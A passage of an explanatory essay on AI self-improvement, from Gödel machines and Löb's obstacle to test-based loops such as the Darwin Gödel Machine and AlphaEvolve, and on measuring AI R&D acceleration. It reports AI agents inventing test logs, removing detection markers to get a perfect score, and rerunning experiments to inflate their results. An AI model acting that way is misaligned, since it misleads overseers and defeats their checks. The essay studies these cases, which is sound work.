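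A formal proof can help show which assumptions a theorem needs, even if nobody reads the proof. Anyone can delete an assumption from a Lean theorem, run the checker again and see which steps fail. If none do, the theorem holds more generally than its author stated. If some do, the checker shows where the old argument used the assumption, but not whether a different argument could avoid it. For example, rerunning the checker on Alpöge's 17 million lines will not show whether Hooley's theorem on repeating decimals can be made unconditional. To make it unconditional, a person or an AI system would have to work out whether Alpöge's method also applies to the Dedekind zeta functions.

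## Self-improvement that proves each change beforehand

Necula's receiver runs a stranger's program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. An AI system could similarly change its own code only when it has proved that the change is an improvement. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a system, which he called a Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is a clear example of self-improvement that depends on mathematics, because the machine can't rewrite itself without first proving a theorem.

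### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, as a robot's control program does. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites of the software that it can prove to be worthwhile. Its designers give it axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the computer's memory
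- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- the environment, as far as people know how it responds to the machine, perhaps only in terms of probabilities
- rewards and costs, such as a rule that a certain input adds 3 to the total reward
- the utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a description of itself without circularity. For example, programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code.

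The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, delete a theorem, or record the contents of part of the memory. None of these operations can introduce an invalid step.
2. Such a program can also propose a rewrite of the machine's software.
3. An instruction called `check` tests whether the latest theorem is a target theorem. A target theorem states that at a certain time *t*₁, switching to the proposed rewrite has higher utility than continuing to search.
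4. If it is, and there is still time before *t*₁, the machine hands control to the rewrite just after *t*₁. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

In simplified notation, the target theorem is

*u*(switch at *t*₁) > *u*(keep searching at *t*₁)

The right-hand side includes the value of anything the searcher might find later. Suppose a rewrite would earn the machine 100 units of reward, but by searching longer it could expect to find a better one and earn 120. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching. The machine switches to a rewrite only when it would expect to earn less by continuing to search.

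Schmidhuber calls such changes "globally optimal", but the theorem compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would do if it kept searching, not with every program that could exist. The result also holds only if the axioms are true, while Schmidhuber assumes just that they are consistent. A Gödel machine with a false axiom, such as seL4's assumption that memory always keeps the values stored in it, could prove that a harmful rewrite was beneficial.

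Some target theorems would be easy to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that begins with an elaborate general method, which needs a very long set-up phase before it earns any reward. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever always earns a reward, a short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing the lever.

Other proofs could take far too long to find. Schmidhuber's searcher gives every proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰ of that time. Even if the program needed only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher might take around 10²³ steps to find it, or three million years at a billion steps per second. But the optimality theorem holds whichever searcher the machine starts with, and systems such as AlphaProof search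 much more efficiently.

Nobody has to read the proofs, but people supply the axioms and the utility function, and no proof can correct a utility function that misstates what they want. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot whenever its dirt sensor reads zero. The robot might validly prove that a rewrite that makes it cover the sensor has higher utility than one that makes it clean faster, even though covering the sensor would make it worse at cleaning.

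### Improvements it would miss

A Gödel machine can only make a change if it can prove that the change is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that this requirement always excludes infinitely many true improvements. A program can list all the provable improvements by working through every possible proof, but no program can list all the true ones. If the machine missed only a finite number, a program could list those along with the provable ones, and the list would be complete, which is impossible.

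People often adopt changes because they did well in tests, without a formal proof. This is a reason to doubt Schmidhuber's view that we shouldn't worry about a machine missing improvements it can't prove, because people can't do much about them either. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires statistical evidence that a change is an improvement instead of a formal proof, so its guarantee is weaker.

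Proving that a change is an improvement also doesn't free a machine from the general limits of computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the searcher and all its possible rewrites are programs. So however often the machine rewrites itself, it cannot answer a question that no program with the same access to outside information could answer.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a scheme in which language models improve themselves through introspection is equivalent to a Gödel machine, and so has the same optimality guarantee. The same conditions must also apply, including the need to prove the target theorem before each change.

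### Löb's theorem

The hardest changes to justify are those that affect how the system will approve later changes. A simplified system shows why. It reasons in a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has two steps:

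1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe. This follows from the successor's code.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can hardly ever prove the second step, even though the system already acts on whatever T proves. His theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory T proves "if T proves *P*, then *P*" for some sentence *P*, then T also proves *P*.

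The proof is short if one starts from Gödel's theorem that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves *P*, then *P*".
2. Add the axiom "*P* is false" to T, and call the result T\*. Since *P* is false in T\*, it follows there that T does not prove *P*.
3. T fails to prove *P* exactly when T\* is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "*P* is false" is a way of proving *P*. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out in T\*, so T\* proves its own consistency.
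4. By Gödel's theorem, T\* must therefore be inconsistent.
5. So T together with "*P* is false" leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves *P*.

Now let *P* be "this action is safe". The system can prove the second step of its argument only for actions that T already proves safe. It would have to find a safety proof for every action its successor might take, before the successor existed, and a system that could do that would have little need for a successor.

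Every theorem of T may be true, and people may have excellent reasons to believe so, even though T itself cannot prove it.

Löb's theorem also complicates one of Schmidhuber's examples, in which he suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief interruption. A faster searcher finds rewrites sooner, but this is useful only if the rewrites are good. To prove in general that they will be, the machine would have to prove that its own target theorems are true. Changes like the one in the lever example avoid this difficulty because the machine can work out the reward directly, without relying on proofs it has yet to find.

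### Why the chain of successors runs down

A system can justify relying on a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory of arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The system that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor that relies on proofs in the same way.

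Each generation may be faster than the one before, but its theory proves less. It also can't rely on all of its predecessor's results, because T₂ can't prove that everything T₃ proves is true.

One simple answer is to start with a very high number. A reviewer suggested roughly this in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compiled while assessing research in this field. A system that began with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀ could hand over to a successor every second for more than 30 years. This seems good enough in practice for a single line of successors, but it would not let a system rely on an exact copy of itself, because the copy has the same theory rather than a weaker one.

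It also would not help with what *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a research workshop, calls the notebook problem. A system proves a difficult theorem and writes the result in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and can infer that T proves the theorem. But to conclude that the theorem is true, it would again need the step that Löb's theorem blocks. If the notebook contained the whole proof, as Lean's libraries do, the system could go through the steps again and reach the conclusion directly. It cannot do this for a successor's future actions, because the proofs about those actions do not exist yet.

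### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to know which designs have this property.

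Herreshoff proposed one answer, which colleagues named Marcello's waterfall. It is an endless sequence of theories in which each can be used to verify the next, so the chain of successors never has to end. The drawback appears when a system has a goal to achieve rather than a danger to avoid.

Suppose a system has to press a button once, and it doesn't matter when. It can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way about the next. No system ever presses the button, although each had a proof that one would. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the strongest remedies for Löb's obstacle lead to contradictions and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

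A modified version of the waterfall avoids endless delay, but these systems still cannot trust themselves as they are. Each one has to change its theory before its predecessor can trust it. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a system with a strict safety rule might even have reason to destroy itself, because it can't prove that its own future actions will be safe. The waterfall systems avoid this only by constantly rewriting themselves.

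The workshop report also includes a stronger requirement, that a system that sees an exact copy of itself facing the same decision should be able to save time by doing what the copy does. A reader objected that this could be dangerous. If someone told the system that it was about to take some action, whatever the action was, it might reason that it takes only safe actions, conclude that this one must be safe, and take it. The problem was then limited to copies that have worked out the decision for themselves. This objection is a good reason not to treat Löb's theorem purely as a nuisance, because the theorem rules out some foolish kinds of self-trust.

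### Vingean reflection

*Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why a system should not expect to predict its successor's actions. If the system could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

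The usual mathematical model of a rational agent violates this principle. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and to find it, the agent normally has to work out what it would do later in every possible situation. Fallenstein and Soares instead studied agents that use formal proofs, because a proof can establish that all of a successor's actions will have some property without listing them. They thought real AI systems were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered such agents the best formal model available.

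Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar then implemented one solution in HOL4, a proof assistant. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) gives the example of an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file. The simplest safe design requires a proof that the new version protects the file and a check that the part responsible for replacements has not changed. The proof checker in this design never changes, so people need to establish its reliability only once.

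Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to allow changes to the replacement mechanism as well. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, together with any later versions it lets in, will behave safely through *t* replacements. The current system installs *v* only if it receives a proof in HOL, the logic of HOL4, of the following statement:

for every *t*, if there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(*t*, *v*)

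Inaccessible cardinals are the very large infinite sizes that also appear in the comparison of Lean's logic with set theory. Assuming one more of them gives a slightly stronger theory. With *t* + 1 of them, HOL can show that whatever it proves using only *t* of them is true. So if there are *t* + 1 of them, the new version is safe for *t* replacements. The current system is then safe for *t* + 1 replacements, because installing the new version counts as one. This is the same standard that the current system sets for its replacement, so the pattern can repeat.

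The countdown remains, but it is now part of the goal. No version has to use a weaker logic than the one before, because each proof covers every value of *t*. Proving safety for any number of replacements requires any number of nested inaccessible cardinals. These exist if a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, exists. Set theorists often assume that one does, but ordinary mathematics does not need it.

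Writing the software revealed problems that the theory had not. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem apply to many types of object. An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy considered the result new and important, but pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied it to a real self-updating program. They also did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like this immediately. That shortage matters less now that Claude can write a proof checker and prove it sound, as it did with con-leche.

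A more modest approach has already worked in practice. Milawa, a theorem prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, can replace its entire proof checker if it receives a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one could also prove. Milawa doesn't have to prove that these theorems are true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The new checker is guaranteed to be at least as trustworthy as the old one. However, Milawa cannot adopt a checker with stronger axioms, even if those axioms are true. This limit matters little for many improvements, such as a faster way to check the same proofs.

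### Probabilities in place of proofs

People expect that they will probably have better reasons for their opinions after thinking for longer, and they rarely demand a proof that those future opinions will be true. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that treats its own future beliefs in a similar way.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or refuted them, and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. The probabilities act as prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on the statements. The inductor sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor kept making the same kind of mistake, some program could exploit the pattern to make such profits.

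Such a program learns to trust its later probabilities. Even if it currently assigns a statement a low probability, it assigns at least about 95% on the assumption that its later probability for the statement will be above 95%.

Self-reference could still cause trouble, as in the statement "my future probability for this statement will be below 50%". If the future probability is exactly 50%, the statement is false, so complete trust in the future value would be a mistake. The inductor gives the statement a very low probability if it assumes that its future probability will be exactly 50%, but a probability of about 50% if it assumes that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the inductor avoids the paradox by relying on its future beliefs only to a limited precision. The inductor also trusts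 its own deductions in a weaker sense than Löb's theorem forbids. Roughly, it comes to expect no contradiction among proofs up to any particular length, without ruling one out among all proofs at once.

These guarantees hold only in the long run and do not specify when the probabilities will become reliable. They also concern a single program that thinks for longer. They do not show that the program should trust a newly designed successor, or what the program should do.

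*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that do make decisions, by choosing the option with the highest expected utility. It credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but this alone doesn't show that such an agent would keep its goals and methods.

Their first result concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance for everything it might observe. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it makes decisions. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same outward behaviour without it. The two plans have the same expected utility, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. But this agent has already made all its later decisions, so it doesn't need to trust a successor whose choices it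 can't foresee.

A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose a green or a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes it will choose red the other time with probability *p*, then red has an expected value of 5*p* dollars and green 10(1 − *p*) dollars. It will choose red whenever *p* is greater than ⅔, even though choosing green both times would earn more. Such an agent has good reason to change how it makes decisions.

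Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent won't want to change if they assume that it never meets such traps. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for more realistic ones. One of these is, roughly, that the agent expects its later self to choose well. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if this expectation is wrong by at most a small amount ε, the conclusion is also off by at most ε. It does not show that the error will be small.

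### Whether real systems would meet the obstacle

In 2016, some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that Löb's theorem would matter to practical AI. One expected AI systems to use logic when it was helpful without basing all their decisions on proofs. Another thought that a system could judge its own reliability as people do, from evidence such as how often it has been right.

In a reply that Open Philanthropy published with the reviews, a member of MIRI wrote that the systems MIRI had in mind did not have to be any more like theorem provers than people are. MIRI used logic because it made the problem precise enough to study.

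The reviewers' expectation describes today's systems well. Claude uses Lean to test mathematical ideas, but it doesn't need a formal proof before it writes code. Löb's obstacle would matter in practice if developers required such a system to prove that its successor was safe, and also let the successor change the rules for approving later systems.

Even a self-improving system that specialises in formal proof can avoid the obstacle. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that use a language model to prove theorems and can rewrite their own instructions, tools and methods. A fixed program outside the agents' control checks every proof with Lean, calculates the scores, rejects proofs that contain `sorry` and undoes any changes the agents make to the checking software.

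The first agent made a single attempt at each problem and solved 12.7% (about 31) of the 244 test problems that the team had kept separate. The practice problems became harder as the agents improved, and after 15 generations the best agent solved 45.1% (about 110). When the practice problems stayed the same, the best agent solved only 32.0%.

Lean checked the agents' theorems but did not prove that any rewrite was an improvement. Some rewrites lowered performance. One ninth-generation agent, which the team had selected for testing, solved 11.9% of the problems, slightly fewer than the original agent. A Gödel machine with true axioms, and with success on those problems as its utility, would not have accepted such a change without proving that it would lead to more success later. But it might not have found a proof for any of the useful rewrites either. The design by Li and colleagues resembles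 the simplest version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system in that the part that judges correctness never changes, so no agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can also make trust possible. Imagine two programs that can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem implies that both will find such a proof and cooperate if they can search long enough, even though each program's choice depends on the other's.

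Let *P* be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If *P* is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and *P* will be true. The programs' theory can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". By Löb's theorem, the theory proves *P*, so the programs cooperate.

Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, which makes the argument more delicate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalises this kind of reasoning in Lean and accounts for proof length. It describes the arguments as laborious and easy to get wrong by hand, and one purpose of the Lean version is to let language models search for new ones. AI systems could therefore help develop the theory of how they can trust one another.

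### Whether anyone has to understand the proofs

Löb's theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. It limits what a system can prove about its successor, whether or not people can read the proofs. Rewriting every proof in clear prose would not remove this limit, because the theory would still prove the same sentences.

A person who studies the system and believes that everything T proves is true can accept the argument for the successor. That belief goes beyond T, and a program with it as an extra axiom could accept the argument too. Fallenstein and Kumar's software does this when it uses an additional inaccessible cardinal to justify a proof that relies on fewer. The stronger assumption removes the obstacle, whether or not a person can follow the proof.

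People still have to decide which assumptions to accept. No experiment on a computer can establish that inaccessible cardinals exist, and a system cannot prove this from weaker axioms. Designers would also have to judge whether a formula such as Safe(*t*, *v*) describes what they mean by safety. Both tasks require people to understand a fairly small number of axioms and definitions, and perhaps some of the theory behind them, but not the proofs that the system finds.

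The Vingean principle implies that a system cannot follow in advance every step of a much more capable successor's reasoning. If approval required this, the system could never approve such a successor. Research on Löb's obstacle therefore looks for ways to trust reasoning that no person or machine has followed in advance.

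## Self-improvement that tests each change instead

People rarely prove in advance that a change to an AI system will help. Suppose an AI programming assistant gets a new tool that runs a project's tests. The tool might be useful, or it might confuse a language model that learned to work with a different one. Proving that it helps would require a theory that predicts how the model responds to almost any text, and nobody has one. It is much easier to give the assistant the tool, have it try a few hundred programming tasks and count how many it solves.

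### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The example comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that rewrites its own code, like Schmidhuber's machine, but relies on tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, a program through which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can read, edit and run code. It then goes through the following cycle 80 times:

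1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt a further 140.

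The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a poor agent may still lead to a good one. The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. When the team kept only the latest working version, one bad change made all later improvements harder.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. Any programmer would understand the changes. For example, the agents gained a way to view and replace particular lines instead of whole files. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The same changes helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the improved code. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. This suggests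 that the improved agents had become better at improving agents.

On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Picking the highest of many scores on a few tasks tends to favor lucky agents as well as well-designed ones.

This self-improvement was limited because the language model never changed and the agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent good at coding tasks would be good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

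In a separate experiment, the team used the same loop to try to stop agents from making false reports. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a project's tests when it had not, and invented a log of the results. To catch this, the team had the software put markers in the log whenever an agent used a tool. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and earned a perfect score because the check could no longer detect false reports. The team discovered this by reading the code changes recorded in the archive.

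Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function could also accept such a change, just as the cleaning robot covers its dirt sensor.

### What AlphaEvolve proved and what it timed

Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. It uses a similar loop to improve particular algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Some of the algorithms it improved are used to train Gemini, the language model AlphaEvolve relies on, so this is self-improvement in a loose sense.

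One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The textbook way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

A simpler trick of the same kind shows how one can check such a method. The product of the complex numbers *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di* is

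(*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*

which seems to need four multiplications. But three are enough: *ac*, *bd* and (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*). Subtracting the first two from the third leaves *ad* + *bc*. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the brackets, and it then holds for all numbers. AlphaEvolve's method has the same form, with 48 products instead of three. Multiplying everything out gives 4,096 coefficients, each of which must be exactly 0 or 1. A computer can check them all in an instant, and a method that passes is correct for every pair of tables.

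AlphaEvolve's other result was a faster kernel. On an AI chip, a kernel is a small program that carries out one demanding operation, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so a kernel cuts them into tiles and works on a few at a time. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size using half of a collection of shapes from real use, and the team tested the rule on the other half. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time.

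Algebra could not have established the 23%, because it is an average over certain shapes on certain chips. Other shapes or a new generation of chips could give a different figure. The kernel's correctness was a separate matter. Different tile sizes change the order of the arithmetic but not the answer, apart from small rounding errors.

For another operation, AlphaEvolve changed low-level code that a compiler had generated. The team compared the new code's output with the old version's on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs. The changes made that kernel about 32% faster.

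People also have to set up the tests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematical experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

### Progress towards automated AI research

AI companies want to automate much more of their research than kernels and coding tools. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment and keeps the change if the result improves. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that he considered the improvements real but not ground-breaking. They included adjusted constants and a change of random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Changing the seed can raise the score without improving the training method.

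The most detailed outside study of a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Its main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

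The public cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the guess does not look like wishful thinking.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. She works at METR but was not involved in the study. Suppose better methods and larger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, doubling the total to four units requires three units from better methods. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress from better methods grows with the square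 root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimated twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. He expects a company whose researchers become more productive to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

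(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research computing, progress doubles. AI alone would raise it by only 46%, since 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but this does not rebut his argument, which is about computing power for experiments. His model also shows that a loop that relies on testing can't speed up without limit just because its proposals come faster, since the tests still need computing power.

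*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the time horizons of publicly available models for METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every four months. The November update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in those human times could put them off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

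Models did worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

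The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Epoch AI gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on AI chips, without internet access. It asked each to find a new method better than a strong existing one.

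Neither came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement from SDPO, but it also slowed training, and the figure drops to 15% after accounting for that. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

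Repeated runs can make a useless method look successful. If its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be almost two points above the average. An automated loop that accepts that result will build its next change on an improvement that does not exist.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra partly reimplemented SDPO without acknowledging it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. So part of their difficulty was in carrying out an idea. Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also suggest a gap between open-ended research and the narrow, easily verified tasks in most AI research benchmarks.

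Despite these failures, AI could greatly speed up AI research even if people still choose the questions and judge the answers, because much of the work consists of writing code, running experiments and adjusting settings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measured acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results.

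### Improvement without a full theory

The neural networks behind these systems also came largely from trial and error. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network and speeds up training. They thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made those distributions unstable, and the networks trained just as well. In 2020 Noam Shazeer found that certain new components improved language models, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". One of those components is now common in leading models.

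Engineers did use mathematics that people can read. They used calculus to work out how to adjust each of a network's billions of numbers to reduce its errors, and they understand this calculation thoroughly. But they had no theory that would have let them predict that a network trained this way would learn to write software.

So AI systems have improved a great deal without proofs that the changes would help or a full explanation of why they did. This is strong evidence against the claim that self-improvement needs foundations people can understand, and equally against the claim that it needs formal ones. It doesn't show that AI could have started without human mathematics, because every system described here was built using some.

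Testing each change also doesn't show that a system's goals stay the same as it improves. If a change made a coding agent more willing to delete files that its user wanted to keep, and no test involved such files, the agent's score would not fall and it could become the parent of many others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their loop could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmarks leave out properties that people care about. A Gödel machine with true axioms would at least evaluate each rewrite using its existing utility function.

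Testing may also become less effective as the remaining improvements get smaller. When an agent solves half of 200 tasks, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 20% to 50%, but not one from 50% to 51%. To have a good chance of detecting the smaller rise, a team would need around 40,000 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same ones. Some changes are also too expensive to test repeatedly, since no company can train its largest model 20 times to compare 20 settings.

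### Whether mathematics will speed it up

Theory can help when tests take too much computing power. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network, has a best value that normally shifts as networks get larger. Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied infinitely wide networks mathematically and worked out how to adjust training so that the best value stays nearly the same. With colleagues, they then found good settings for a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than a published model of that size. The search took about 7% as much computing power as the main training run.

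An AI that is much better at mathematics than people might find many such shortcuts. According to the online essay *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, AI will probably surpass people in pure mathematics first, because it can set itself almost unlimited practice problems. Soon afterwards, it would make many years' worth of progress in network design and training methods. It would still have to run experiments, but they would be more informative than most that people run today.

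There is little public evidence of this so far. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by finding better tile sizes, not through its new way to multiply matrices. The new method saves one multiplication in 49, or about 2%, and its extra additions can easily outweigh that saving. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, comes closer. In 2022 it found exact methods suited to particular chips, which multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual method on the same hardware, but DeepMind did not report using them to train its models.

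No published case clearly shows that a theorem discovered by AI improved an AI system. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, partly because most of AI's major mathematical results are just a few months old. Companies also have good reason to keep such discoveries secret. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

Epoch AI's experiment is more direct evidence that skill in mathematics does not quickly turn into skill in AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped find a flaw in Lean's kernel that summer, but it could not invent a good training method. Stronger mathematicians may do better, but a theorem about learning has to assume something about the data, and nobody has an exact mathematical description of human language. Researchers would have to test experimentally whether the assumptions were close enough to the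 truth, as engineers do with the equations of fluid flow.

An AI system could run those experiments too. If it derived a new training method from a theorem that nobody had read, it could train a small model with the method and measure the result. The method could work even if nobody understood the theorem, but people might then find it harder to predict when the method would stop working.

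## What people must understand to oversee self-improvement

Researchers disagree about whether trial and error, which has improved AI systems so much, can also keep them safe. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would get the chance to correct a serious mistake.

### The case for a theory

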